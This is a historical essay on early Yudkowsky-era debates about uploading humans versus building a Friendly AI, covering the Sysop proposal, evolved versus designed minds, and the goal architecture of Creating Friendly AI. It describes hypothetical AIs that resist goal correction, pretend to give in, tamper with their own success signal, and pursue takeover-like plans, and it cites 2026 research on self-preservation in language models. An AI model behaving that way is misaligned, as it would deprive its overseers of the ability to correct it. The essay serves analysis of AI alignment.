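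Around this time, Yudkowsky offered to help den Otter's group. He would put its members through the uploading machinery, start them all at once and walk away. Or the group could upload him first, and he would act as a judge who kept the others' upgrades in step without being upgraded himself. If they didn't trust him, he could write an AI to do the job. He made the offer while listing reasons why the plan was technologically impossible, so he may not have expected to carry it out.

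In his reply of 1 December, den Otter called the idea an elegant compromise and offered to help write a specialised AI for the purpose. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky was clever enough to hide almost anything in an AI's code, so the group would still have to trust him, though den Otter thought he probably deserved more trust than most people.

A judge who never gets upgraded soon has to supervise minds far more intelligent than he is. He might manage it for as long as he controls their hardware and can stop them all, but then he holds the power that the group refused to give to any of its members. If he is upgraded to keep pace with them, he becomes a Power himself. If the members can find a judge they trust that much, they have little selfish reason left to go first.

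### A treaty among Powers

On 12 March 2000 Yudkowsky reopened the debate in a thread he titled *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*. He saw humans and AIs as points on a single continuum of minds, so if a human could supervise a fair upload, someone could build an AI to do the same. He called this AI a Sysop Mind, after the system operators who run shared computers. It would let den Otter upload and improve himself as much as he liked, but it would stay more intelligent than him and prevent him from harming anyone.

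Den Otter asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He said few people on the list would accept a government implant that corrected their behaviour, and he did not see why greater intelligence should make such an arrangement acceptable. He distrusted AIs no more than he distrusted uploaded humans, he said, but an AI had a mind of its own, while the dumb computers he wanted to use for uploading were only tools. Each member of his group might upload into a separate capsule, which would then be shot into space. He would support a Sysop only temporarily, and only in desperate circumstances.

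Yudkowsky asked what the people in the capsules would do next. If the laws of physics gave defenders an absolute advantage, all the uploads would be safe, but the history of weapons suggested otherwise. If attackers had the advantage, the uploads would fight until one of them controlled everything. They would want a peace treaty, and since none could trust a human to enforce it, they would build a Sysop anyway. When another member, sayke, asked what would happen if he wanted to be the treaty himself, Yudkowsky replied, "You're an agent, not a tool." A Sysop with goals of its own would also be an agent, but Yudkowsky preferred it because its makers could choose those goals.

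### One winner in a thousand

On 14 March Yudkowsky wrote that a Sysop had at least a 30 per cent chance of working, while uploading without one had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of working for any given person, even if the technology existed. He called everything else irrelevant. When Den Otter asked where the figures came from, Yudkowsky admitted that he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air", but said that the 0.1 per cent followed from symmetry.

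In the symmetry argument, a thousand people upload and at most one can win, so their chances of winning add up to no more than 100 per cent. If no one has an advantage over the others, each person's chance is at most 0.1 per cent. If the project has only a one in ten chance of producing a winner, each person's chance falls to 0.01 per cent.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that there will be a single winner, that the members cannot make a binding agreement to spare one another, and that the winner won't share. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much the result depends on these assumptions. Its figures assume that the technology works and that nobody has an advantage.

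| What happens among the thousand | Each member's chance of benefiting |
|---|---:|
| One winner, who never shares | 0.1% |
| A 10% chance of an agreement that protects everyone; otherwise one winner, who never shares | 10.1% |
| No agreement, but a 30% chance that the winner shares with everyone | 30.1% |

Small chances of mercy or agreement matter far more than the chance of winning. The last row is especially awkward for Yudkowsky because he insisted in the same post that humans are a special case of AIs. For the 999 who lose, a victorious upload is another Power that they don't control. If an upload is as likely as a Sysop to treat them well, their prospects are the same under either, and each of them also had a small chance of winning. Yudkowsky's wording on 15 March is consistent with this, since he said only that uploading could make a *difference* for one person at most. The day before,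 however, he had called 0.1 per cent a person's chance of survival, which is true only if the winner abandons everyone else.

Yudkowsky had good reason to think that den Otter might kill off the rest of humanity, because den Otter had said that doing so could turn out to be the logical course for any ascending mind. But in March 1999 Yudkowsky had argued that a human whose self survived the change wouldn't kill off other humans. The figure of 0.1 per cent fits a winner like den Otter much better than it fits uploads in general.

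Den Otter replied on 18 March that the calculation was right only "if there can be only one". Even then, he preferred 0.1 per cent control over his fate to none, and he said a made-up number might really be smaller than 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky asked whether he would rather have a guaranteed six-billionth of the solar system's mass or a one in six billion chance of getting all of it. Den Otter chose the guaranteed share but called the odds unrealistic, because his actual rivals were a small technological elite. He added that the AI was a gamble as well.

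Yudkowsky then defended a range of 10 to 70 per cent for the AI. He argued that to go below 10 per cent, someone would need to be over 90 per cent sure that advanced minds acquire hostile goals from outside or that nobody can give a mind stable goals, and that no one knew enough to be so confident. But someone can be unsure of each step in a plan and still think it unlikely that all of them will succeed. His argument also leaves out the chance that, even if stable goals are possible, hurried programmers would choose bad ones or implement good ones incorrectly.

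### Whether deterrence could hold

Den Otter accepted the range as reasonable, if somewhat optimistic, and said it applied to uploads too. In a message that Yudkowsky answered on 26 March, Den Otter argued that uploads had two chances to survive. They could make a deal, probably based on mutually assured destruction, in which each could still retaliate after an attack. He expected deterrence to work for highly rational Powers because it had worked for irrational humans. If the deal failed, each upload would still have the 0.1 per cent chance of winning the war.

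Yudkowsky conceded that if a group of equal Powers with independent hardware ever came to exist, deterrence might have a 20 to 40 per cent chance of keeping them stable. But he added, "I really don't think you can get there from here." To get from the basement laboratory to that final balance, the group could never once let a member gain a runaway lead or the ability to strike first without being destroyed in return. Whoever first learned to rewrite their own source code would also see the danger of someone else doing so next, and would immediately write a Sysop to prevent it.

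Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of this objection. If the group must get through fifty upgrades, and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping everyone in step, the chance of completing all fifty is about 8 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance of stability at the end, each member's overall chance is roughly 2 per cent. This is more than twenty times the 0.1 per cent that Yudkowsky had called a simple fact, but still well below his lowest estimate for AI. He could therefore still prefer AI without the 0.1 per cent argument, but his preference would then rest on guesses about the engineering of both uploads and AI.

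Den Otter also wanted several Sysops if there had to be any, perhaps three to ten, voting on each decision like the redundant computers in the Space Shuttle. Yudkowsky thought several minds with the same architecture were likely to cause trouble, and preferred to build the redundancy into a single mind. Eugen Leitl soon made a much fuller case against a single guardian.

Yudkowsky and den Otter never agreed about which kind of mind could safely change itself. Yudkowsky mentioned patients with damage to the right side of the brain who are paralyzed in an arm or leg, do not know it, and invent excuses when asked to move it. An upload damaged during an upgrade might be just as sure that nothing was wrong. He trusted a seed AI more because its makers would design it to tolerate change. Den Otter agreed that humans couldn't be trusted, but saw no reason to trust an AI more than the flawed people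 who had programmed it.

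## 2000 to 2001: the argument that evolved minds cannot be trusted with great power

Den Otter saw no reason to trust an AI more than the flawed people who had programmed it. For several years Yudkowsky answered that the programmers' flaws would hardly matter, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would find out for itself what was right. In 2000 and 2001 he came to doubt this, and concluded that people would have to design Friendliness into the machine. He then needed another reason to prefer an AI to an uploaded person, and argued that evolved minds could not be trusted with great power.

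### From discovering morality to designing it

In December 1998 Bostrom argued in an email discussion that the makers of a superintelligence should give it strong moral drives and a high regard for human survival. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a mind that can recognise what is good may not want to do it. Yudkowsky (1998) called this proposal exactly the wrong answer. He wanted programmers to make an AI look for correct moral answers, because any values they chose for it might be bad or badly defined. He wrote that an AI with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for ever while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom.

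He gave built-in values a 1 per cent chance of saving humanity if the alternative was extermination. Even then, someone would have to ban the enhancement of human intelligence or impose the same values on enhanced people. He thought that imposing lasting values on an existing human mind would make success another hundred times less likely, or one in ten thousand. He already believed that a human mind would be much harder to correct than a new one, and he kept this belief after changing his mind about the rest.

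His confidence came from an argument he had devised in 1997 and took apart in 2008 in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of retrospective essays. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of any action is then:

*p* × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

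The second term is zero whatever anyone does, so people should act as if life has meaning, however small *p* is. Humans had failed to discover that meaning in 2,500 years of philosophy, so they should build a superintelligence to discover it. If the superintelligence then killed everyone, either that was the right thing to do or no action was right.

By 2008 Yudkowsky thought the argument had more flaws than he could count. The main one was that he had taken "right" to mean whatever logic could compel any mind to do. The calculation does not show that such logic exists, or that a superintelligence would be harmless without it. Bostrom had already pointed out much of the problem in his remark about wicked geniuses.

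Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 when, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky did not want to accept help from someone who would regret giving it, so he began to work out how a programmer could write a fallback morality into an AI in case logic did not supply one.

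Yudkowsky gave a more philosophical reason at the time in a footnote to *Creating Friendly AI*. He wrote that he had realised that an objective morality, if anyone found one, might still require a mind to start with certain values. Accepting this let him also consider that there might be no objective morality, and ask which preferences would be defensible without one. By June 2001 he regarded objective morality as only one possibility.

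The two accounts are compatible, and the change was probably slower than either suggests. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalls that in 2001 he still saw Friendly AI as a contingency plan and had not accepted that his old strategy was wrong in any important way. He could admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been mistaken, then 20 per cent, without starting again on a new strategy.

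Once Yudkowsky could no longer count on all sufficiently intelligent minds reaching the same values, a mind's starting values mattered more. This strengthened the case for uploads, which would at least start with recognisably human values, so he had to explain what was wrong with those values as a starting point.

### Why would an AI want to be friendly?

Yudkowsky gave part of the explanation in September 2000, in an email thread called *Why would AI want to be friendly?* A participant using the name Zero Powers had imagined himself in the AI's place. He thought he would probably find humans too inferior to deserve his attention, and would feel exploited when they brought him their "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky replied that Zero Powers would feel this way because he was an evolved human, with inherited machinery for detecting cheats and avoiding exploitation, so one could not infer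 an AI's goals from his intuitions.

Michael Lorrey, who had earlier proposed lie detectors for prospective uploads, was more hopeful. He argued that an AI made by humans would also be a product of evolution, and that it would learn how markets work and help people in order to earn more computing power and autonomy. Yudkowsky answered that an AI would not necessarily behave like its makers just because evolution had shaped them. Lorrey had assumed that the AI would want independence but had not explained where this desire would come from.

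Jon Reeves asked why an AI would want to be *un*friendly. Exterminating several billion people would take a lot of time and energy, and he thought most intelligent beings valued diversity. Yudkowsky agreed that the AI would have no motive for hostility. The danger, he said, was that it might see no particular difference between people and other matter and use them for spare parts. It would not value diversity either, unless something had caused it to. An AI could come to value being friendly to humans simply because "the programming team put it there."

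Earlier in the thread, Zero Powers had suggested that Yudkowsky was making the same mistake, since he seemed to expect an AI to be friendly to people who were friendly to it. Yudkowsky said the AI would not reciprocate. He thought programmers needed to be friendly because friendly programmers would tell the AI the truth and honestly try to help it understand, and that a coherent mind could not be built any other way.

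One of his replies, to Zero Powers, was much weaker. He argued that if all ultimate goals are arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do". But an AI with an arbitrary goal already has something to do, and an AI with no goals has no reason to grant a request. Two days later he told Reeves that programmers must supply the goal, which avoids this problem.

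These replies imply that an AI would have human motives only if something put them there, but in an upload, the scan would do so. Zero Powers had frankly described how at least one uploaded person might feel about requests from slower minds. The scan would also copy his affections, which an AI would lack unless someone built them in. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, warns that designers who expect an AI to have human vices will guard against the wrong failures, and that those who expect it to have human virtues will not do the work of creating them. The makers of an upload would get both the vices and the virtues, without knowing which would prevail.

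### Retaliation and selfishness

Yudkowsky had set aside some time that September to write what he called a small paper on the subject. In April 2001 he announced in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that the draft was more than twice as long as the rest of the design document it belonged to. The fourth chapter of the published version, *Creating Friendly AI*, is about the differences between evolved and designed minds.

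The chapter begins with the example of a punch in the nose. A human who is punched is ready to hit back before having time to think. Yudkowsky suggested that a young AI might conclude only that it had better not stand there next time. To invent retaliation from scratch, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate and aimed at the AI as a whole, rather than at its memory chips or the traffic system it was running. It would also need to see that it and the attacker were opponents, as in chess, and that hitting back might discourage later attacks. Humans can skip this reasoning. People are less likely to attack someone who hits back, so evolution gave our ancestors the impulse to retaliate long before they could have understood its purpose.

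An AI might still learn from humans that retaliation is sometimes useful. It would then have a reason to retaliate whenever doing so served its supergoal, the goal it pursues for its own sake, but no separate desire for revenge. People often told Yudkowsky that such an AI would turn retaliation into an instinct because instincts are faster. He estimated the gain in speed at 1 per cent at most. The AI would also sometimes retaliate when doing so worked against its supergoal, so by its own standards the instinct would do more harm than good. He thought the same reasoning applied to other human drives that people expected an AI to acquire because they were useful.

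He treated selfishness, meaning a whole system of goals centred on the individual who has them, in the same way. Human goals are broadly alike, but each person's goals centre on that person, because natural selection acts mainly on individuals and their close relatives. An AI would need to know about itself and keep itself in working order, but it could regard itself as Yudkowsky regarded his computer, as very useful but not valuable for its own sake. He argued that if self-reference were enough to produce selfishness, a goal system would come to value itself rather than the whole AI. Humans value the whole human because that is what reproduces.

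On this view, the designers of a Friendly AI have no selfishness to remove, because they never put any in. Making an evolved mind safe would mean suppressing the selfishness it already had, which Yudkowsky thought would be untenable, especially if the mind could modify itself. He also argued that it would be much easier to make a selfless AI selfish than the reverse. Builders should therefore start with selflessness, since a well-designed AI could correct it if it turned out to be a mistake. An upload would start out selfish, which would be harder to change.

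### The four would-be chiefs

Yudkowsky thought that evolution had given humans both selfish goals and observer-biased beliefs, which are sincere beliefs distorted in favour of the person who holds them. People don't always know when they are acting on selfish goals, which makes those goals harder to guard against. To show how observer-biased beliefs could evolve, he imagined four equally competent people competing to become chief of a tribe 20,000 years ago.

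The first candidate admits that he wants the perks, so nobody has any reason to support him. The second wants to serve the tribe and says, accurately, that she expects to do as well as anyone else, which gives people little reason to choose her. The third also wants to serve the tribe, and he honestly but wrongly believes that he will do far better than the others. The fourth wants the perks and lies about how well she will do, but the other tribespeople have evolved to detect lies.

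The third candidate gathers the most supporters, because his mistake lets him make great promises without lying. If he inherited his tendency to make such mistakes, and chiefs leave more descendants, it will spread. Over many generations, evolution would produce people who seek power and sincerely believe they do so for the good of others.

This makes it hard to choose a safe person to upload. Lorrey's lie detectors might catch the fourth candidate, but the third would pass because he believes what he says. He would also find nothing wrong when he examined himself. After being uploaded, he might sincerely conclude that he was the best person to control the other uploads, or that an upgrade had made him wiser when it had only made him more confident. He could explain away objections just as sincerely.

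Together, the selfish drives and the biased beliefs explain how power could corrupt someone who never decides to abuse it. They also gave Yudkowsky a reason to think that only evolved minds were prone to this kind of corruption. A designed mind would have no drive to favour itself and no mechanism for hiding such a drive. He wrote that such a mind was as likely to start biasing its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in a puddle as in favour of itself. It would not resent its makers' authority either, because resentment of low status also evolved, in tribes where rank helped determine who got food and mates.

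Yudkowsky's distinction depends on how a mind came about, not on whether it runs on a brain or a computer. An upload would be an evolved mind even if it ran on the same machine as a seed AI. Someone could also create biased AIs by making them evolve in competition. Reproducing the human bias would require a society in which AIs could cooperate, compete and lie, and showed signs of sincerity that were hard to fake. Yudkowsky thought doing this on purpose would be extraordinarily reckless.

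The story of the chiefs plausibly explains how self-deception might have evolved, but it is not evidence that it evolved that way. The story depends on a tribe that is good at spotting liars but bad at discounting sincere boasts. A tribe that remembered how its last few boastful chiefs had turned out might well prefer the second candidate. The story also covers how people win power but not how they use it. The third candidate might make a vain but harmless chief. He would become a tyrant only if selfish motives guided his decisions in office and the bias stopped him from noticing. A thought experiment cannot settle whether power does this to people, but psychologists can study it.

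### The limits of human selfishness

The same chapter contains a good argument for starting with a human. Some people had proposed giving AIs a selfish supergoal to make them more efficient, but Yudkowsky objected that the result would be nothing like a selfish person. Other instincts limit human selfishness, partly because becoming a threat to society was often a bad strategy even for our ancestors. An AI that valued only itself would be selfish "like a bacterium is selfish", with no sense of when it was going too far. He was not sure that even the best evolutionary psychologists understood human restraint well enough to reproduce it. An upload would have this restraint without anyone having to understand it.

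Yudkowsky's account of friendship also counts in favour of uploads. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent, even an AI whose ultimate goal was to exterminate humanity, will see the value of alliances while others can help or hurt it. True human friends also stay loyal when loyalty brings them no immediate advantage. He suspected that evolution favoured this because people who dropped their friends too readily lost allies they would need later, and because everyone prefers a loyal ally. Only this kind of loyalty would protect ordinary people from a mind that no longer needed them, and an AI would not develop it unless its programmers built it in.

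Yudkowsky quoted the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers". Evolved creatures act on their instincts whether or not those instincts still benefit them. An upload with nothing to fear from anyone might therefore go on feeling sympathy and shame, although restraint that evolved among near-equals might not survive great power. Because it would still act on old instincts, the upload would also go on overrating itself after it no longer needed anyone's support.

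Which tendency would prevail depends on how strong each is in circumstances no human has experienced, and on which ones the upload chooses to edit. The third would-be chief might keep his sympathy for the tribe and still believe the tribe would be best off if nobody could remove him. The limits on human selfishness are a reason to expect fewer uploads to become deliberately cruel, but they offer less protection against people who are sure they mean well.

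### Whether a designed mind is any different

Yudkowsky's claims about what an AI would feel were better supported than his claims about what it would do. An AI could be incapable of resentment or pride and still be dangerous. By his own reasoning about alliances, an AI with the wrong supergoal would cooperate while it was weak and stop once it was strong enough to do without people. To observers, this would look much like power corrupting a decent person. But the person's goals might once have been good, whereas the AI's would have been wrong from the start, so its programmers might discover the problem by inspecting its goals at that point. If they could not do so reliably, they would be no better off with an AI than with a human.

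Selfish behaviour can also return as a means to another end. In Yudkowsky's example, a traffic-control AI needs 512 gigabytes of memory to model congestion, so it has a reason to object when someone removes a gigabyte. He accepted that an AI would look after itself like this, but expected a Friendly AI to stop as soon as this conflicted with Friendliness. This is reassuring only if the supergoal is correct. He warned in a footnote that a traffic controller with no higher goal than preventing congestion might run over pedestrians to speed up traffic, because it had never occurred to the AI that this was bad.

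Steve Omohundro and Bostrom later extended the point. *Existential Indifference* (2026) summarises their argument that a wide range of final goals would lead capable systems to preserve themselves and acquire resources. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) similarly claims that self-preserving behaviour can appear as a side effect of competence in AI systems with access to tools and enough awareness of their situation.

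Yudkowsky qualified his remark about the tadpole. He wrote that a fault in an AI is more likely to affect something inside the system than something in a puddle, so malfunctions that make an AI value part of itself may be more common than others. For example, it might come to value the internal signal of success more than the success itself. He did not think such a fault was more likely to persist than one that made the AI value a random particle, but this depends on how good the AI is at finding its own errors.

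In 2001, Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to read much of the internet and learn that humans retaliate, but he thought it would treat this as a fact about humans, with no effect on its own motives. Modern language models, however, learn by imitating human writing. *Existential Indifference* suggests that the self-preserving behaviour seen in experiments on them is most likely a pattern learned from text that reflects the human instinct to survive. If so, a designed mind can acquire evolved traits without a programmer choosing them. Researchers disagree about how much the experiments show. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the criticism that some apparent self-preservation may result from conflicting instructions.

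Yudkowsky came close to predicting this, again in a footnote. He wrote that a fairly stupid AI might find "punch back" in its memories of human literature and act on it. But an AI that understood context so poorly, he added, might equally well try to strangle its attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it.

So the contrast between evolved and designed minds holds if an AI's makers actually choose its goals, and choose well. Such an AI need not have any of the faults Yudkowsky found in humans. But this compares an AI that turned out as intended with an ordinary person, and the AI might turn out badly. Choosing between an upload and an AI would require comparing the risk that each will fail.

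### The upload as a benchmark

Yudkowsky proposed such a comparison later in *Creating Friendly AI*. He wanted an AI to arrive at values that did not depend on its programmers' personal quirks, and he listed requirements for its solution. One was that the solution should be at least as good as any that a living human, or an uploaded human who had become superintelligent through self-improvement, could develop. The AI's risk of failure should also be lower than the risk of such an upload failing morally because of "inherent turpitude or a messed-up self-enhancement".

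He allowed an exception for an AI that was not clearly that safe, provided its extra risk was small compared with the extra danger of waiting. Meanwhile, people might destroy themselves with nanotechnology or biological weapons, or someone else might build an unfriendly AI. He applied the same test to whether to use the Friendly AI already available or wait for a better one.

To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose an uploaded candidate has a 10 per cent chance of having a bad character that the selectors missed, and a 20 per cent chance of being ruined by a botched enhancement. If these risks are independent, the chance that the upload avoids both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, so its risk of failure is 28 per cent. An AI with a 25 per cent risk of failure passes the test because its risk is lower than the upload's.

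If the AI's risk is 35 per cent, seven percentage points higher than the upload's, the decision depends on the danger of waiting. The table assumes that the AI is ready now, that the upload will take longer, and that a catastrophe during the wait would leave nobody to benefit from the upload.

| Invented chance of catastrophe while waiting | Chance of a good outcome with the AI now | Chance of a good outcome after waiting for the upload | The AI's extra risk as a share of the danger of waiting |
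|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 65% | 68.4% | 140% |
| 40% | 65% | 43.2% | 17.5% |
| 70% | 65% | 21.6% | 10% |

The two options are equally good when the danger of waiting is about 9.7 per cent. Below that, waiting for the upload is better. Above it, the AI offers better odds but may still not meet Yudkowsky's condition, because he asked for the extra risk to be *small* relative to the danger and did not say how small.

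This condition matters most when the danger of waiting is very high. In 1999 Yudkowsky estimated that humanity had at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. This corresponds to the last row of the table, where waiting for the upload leaves only a 21.6 per cent chance of a good outcome. An AI with a 78 per cent risk of failure would offer slightly better odds, so anyone who looked only at the odds would accept it. However, if "small" means no more than a tenth of the danger of waiting, the AI's risk may exceed the upload's by at most seven points, and an AI with a risk above 35 per cent would fail the test.

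The benchmark also moves when uploads improve. If better selection halves the chance of a bad character to 5 per cent, the upload's total risk falls to 24 per cent, and the AI with a 25 per cent risk no longer passes outright. If selection stays the same but safer methods reduce the risk of a botched enhancement from 20 to 5 per cent, the total falls to 14.5 per cent. In this example, defenders of uploads would gain more by making self-enhancement safer than by selecting people of better character. They might also be more likely to succeed, since the third would-be chief would be so hard to screen out.

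Developers can use the same test to decide when to delay. Suppose another year's work would reduce the risk from the AI from 35 to 30 per cent. If there is a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe during that year, waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 65 to 68.6 per cent. Waiting lowers it to 63 per cent if the chance of catastrophe that year is 10 per cent.

In practice, the estimate of the AI's risk would come largely from the people building it. They are evolved minds too, and they compete for money and prestige by promising that their project will turn out best. If the story of the four chiefs is right, the builders who attract the most support will be the ones who sincerely overrate their own designs. The test therefore needs a judge with nothing to gain from the project, or at least a way to estimate the risk that does not depend on the builders' confidence.

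Yudkowsky's own record shows that a sincere builder can be badly wrong. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls being unsure in 2001 whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. The following year he came to see intelligence as a process that steers the future towards whatever goal someone puts into it. He then looked back at the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would definitely have wiped out humanity, a flaw he had missed for six years. As far as the design made sense, it would have filled the universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

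Although he did not turn to uploads in response, he was more open to enhancing humans than the evolutionary argument might suggest. A reader's comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another of the 2008 retrospectives, quotes a message he wrote on 9 December 2002, in which he said he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence. He offered to contribute all his ideas if someone would spend at least $100 million a year and could resolve the legal problems with American drug regulators. He explained that he was working on AI instead because humanity was not paying enough attention to support such projects and computers kept getting faster.

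## 2001: the design meant to let an AI correct its makers' mistakes

The longest chapter of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* tries to plan for honest builders who overrate the AI they are building. He thought it nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes, including mistakes about right and wrong. He tried to design an AI that would find and repair those mistakes, even ones in the machinery it used for repairs. If that worked, it would answer den Otter's complaint about flawed programmers without requiring better ones.

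### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems. Friendliness content is the set of values and judgements an AI holds at a given time, such as the judgement that it should not kill people to solve a maths problem. Acquisition is the ability to learn such content. Structure is whatever makes the AI want to learn it.

He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure, but expected any AI clever enough to be dangerous to be good at learning already. Such an AI might learn exactly what people consider right and ignore it, so the design relied mainly on structure. A sound structure would lead an AI with some bad values to look for its errors. Without one, even an AI with mostly good values would keep its makers' mistakes.

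Yudkowsky wrote that if the AI's structure was excellent, even a programmer who answered its moral questions on gut instinct might end up with the same AI as a programmer with a careful theory. He also supplied some interim content, which he called volition-based Friendliness. The AI would try to do what people asked of it, and would not kill, hurt or alter them against their will. He regarded this as a draft for the AI to improve.

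An upload would have the ordinary human structure. People revise their morals, sometimes for the better, but they also rationalise. Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI with the human ability to revise moral beliefs but without the habit of rationalising.

### Why an AI would defend its mistakes

Suppose programmers give an AI three supergoals and later decide that the third was a mistake. The AI predicts that its future self will work for all three goals if it stops them from deleting the third, but for only two if it lets them. It judges both futures by its present goals, so it resists the change. This reasoning doesn't require pride or fear of death. Yudkowsky noted that, as an exception, the AI might give in if the programmers threatened to destroy it, though pretending to give in would serve its present goals better.

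Subgoals don't cause this trouble. An AI that sets out for a shop to buy milk will turn back when it learns the shop is shut, because the trip was only a way to get the milk. It can even predict that such news would make it want to turn back.

*Creating Friendly AI* uses four imaginary dialogues to show what happens as a programmer improves the design. Each begins with the instruction "Love thy mommy and daddy", and the AI first concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the first dialogue, the AI's supergoals are fixed. The programmer protests that he meant something else and asks it to revise its goals. The AI replies that revising them would lead to fewer copies, and continues with its plan.

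An obvious fix is to give the AI a higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with its goal system. In the second dialogue, the AI gives up on the copies, then works out that it could produce far more satisfaction by rewiring the programmer's brain and converting galaxies into satisfied brain matter. The programmer objects to this too, but the AI points out that he will soon be completely happy with it. The same problem recurs with the higher goal, because the AI now defends that goal as fixed.

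### Treating goals as guesses

Yudkowsky's remedy, which he called external reference semantics, was to make supergoals uncertain in the same way as beliefs about the world. The AI treats its list of goals as its best description so far of something outside itself, called Friendliness. Because that description may be wrong, the AI has no reason to defend it for its own sake. It also has no reason to swap in easier goals, since changing a description does not change what it describes. An AI that edits its concept of the sky to be green will still see a blue sky.

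What the programmers say then counts as evidence. Suppose the AI is 70 per cent sure that one of its goals is right. It expects the programmers to object to 90 per cent of wrong goals and, through their own mistakes, to 10 per cent of right ones, so an objection is nine times likelier if the goal is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the goal is right after one objection is:

(0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.21

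One objection has cut the AI's confidence from 70 to 21 per cent. A second, independent objection would cut it below 3 per cent. A second objection is not independent if it comes from a programmer who shares the first programmer's prejudice, or from the same programmer repeating a mistake.

In Yudkowsky's own example, the AI trusts its programmers more. It starts out 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. If the programmers object once, it becomes 99.9 per cent sure that the action is not Friendly. If they say nothing, its confidence that the action is Friendly rises to about 95 per cent, because they are more likely to speak up about a bad action than a good one.

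The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to ask questions. In another of his examples, it has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the right account of Friendliness if it consults the programmers and a 50 per cent chance if it does not, so cutting itself off from them would be bad by its own standards. The AI therefore needs no separate rule requiring obedience, which matters because it might satisfy such a rule as perversely as it satisfied the programmer in the second dialogue.

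Attaching numbers to goals is not enough to let an AI correct its makers' mistakes. A programmer could call the strength of each goal a "probability" and write code that lowers the number whenever someone types an objection. Yudkowsky warned that such a system would probably come to treat the typed signal as what makes a goal right. It might then find that controlling the keyboard was the easiest way to succeed.

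### Learning how people reach their judgements

An AI that relies on its programmers for evidence will eventually examine how they know what they tell it. Yudkowsky called the causes behind a moral judgement its shapers. They include general principles, habits of thought and factual beliefs, and some shapers cause or correct others.

He imagined someone proposing that an AI give only half weight to the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P. Most listeners would reject this at once because they can see no reason for it. If pressed, they might say that everyone counts equally. If the proposer then claimed that such people were responsible for 90 per cent of all mime performances, the listeners could ask whether that was true. Their replies rest on a more basic principle that anyone who treats people differently must point to a relevant difference between them. An AI that had learned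 this principle could reject many other arbitrary rules without consulting anyone.

The AI could also correct its programmers. Suppose a programmer tells it never to give a certain painkiller to children. The AI traces this instruction to a concern for children and a false belief that the drug is poisonous to them. It keeps the concern, corrects the belief, and concludes that children in pain should have the drug. An AI that had learned only the instruction would continue to withhold the drug.

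People often can't fully explain their judgements. For these cases Yudkowsky proposed anchors, which are judgements that the AI marks as having unknown causes. If a programmer says a plan seems wrong but isn't sure why, the AI looks for the reason by asking questions or studying how people think. It does not discard the judgement just because the first argument for it is bad. The anchor refers to whatever was going on in the programmer's mind, so the AI must not make up a justification that fits.

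This plan makes use of human hypocrisy, since even people acting in their own interest appeal to fairness and the public good. Yudkowsky thought that an AI could learn these justifications and, having no selfish motives of its own, act on them sincerely. The self-deceived candidate for chief would be risky to upload, but his campaign speeches might still be useful for teaching an AI. However, people also give public-spirited reasons for persecutions and wars, sometimes sincerely. The AI would have to tell good justifications from bad ones, and how well it did so would depend on the shapers it had already learned.

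### Repairing the design itself

Because the methods described so far might themselves be mistakes, Yudkowsky added causal validity semantics. Under this scheme, the AI regards itself as the result of a chain of causes, in which the programmers' intentions led to a design that they then wrote as code. If something interferes in this chain, such as a typing error or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory, the AI treats the result as damage and restores what the programmers intended, much as a writer would correct "frqendly" to "friendly".

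The AI can apply the same reasoning to the programmers' intentions, if they arrived at those intentions through thinking they would reject on reflection. It aims to become the AI they would have built had they understood the problem better. If they later decide that causal validity semantics was a bad idea from the start, the AI should be able to agree and rewrite itself without it.

The AI in the third dialogue has this ability. When the programmer protests, it understands that its goals should reflect what a sane programmer wants, and that his later statements probably correct his earlier ones. It agrees to revise its goals, but apologizes for having already transformed the American Midwest.

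In the fourth dialogue, the programmers have integrated the AI's uncertainty about its goals more thoroughly and added two kinds of training. Ethical injunctions are rules the AI follows even when its reasoning at the time seems to favour an exception. Wisdom tournaments are exercises in which it works out, for example, how it would have coped with a crisis if its design had been worse. The AI still guesses that it should fill the universe with copies of the programmer. But it remembers having been wrong about its goals before, and it reasons that a ten-second delay would do much less harm than accidentally destroying the Midwest. So it asks, and the horrified programmer says no before any harm is done.

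On the SL4 list, a member named Anand asked what the theory depended on and what could invalidate it. Yudkowsky replied on 23 June 2002 with an invented conversation between a programmer and an AI named Aileen, and said he should have put something like it in the original text. The programmer points out that in the earlier dialogues the programmers are horrified while the AI cannot see what is wrong. Aileen should therefore treat horrified programmers as a sign that someone has built it badly. The sign is fallible, because selfish programmers might be just as horrified to learn that their AI would not make them kings of the world.

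When Aileen asks what distinguishes the two cases, the programmer answers that the would-be kings would change their minds if they became more intelligent, while the programmers in the dialogues would still think their AIs were mistaken. This answer makes enhanced humans the judges of an AI's mistakes. Anyone who doubts that an upload would keep its good character has reason to doubt those judges too.

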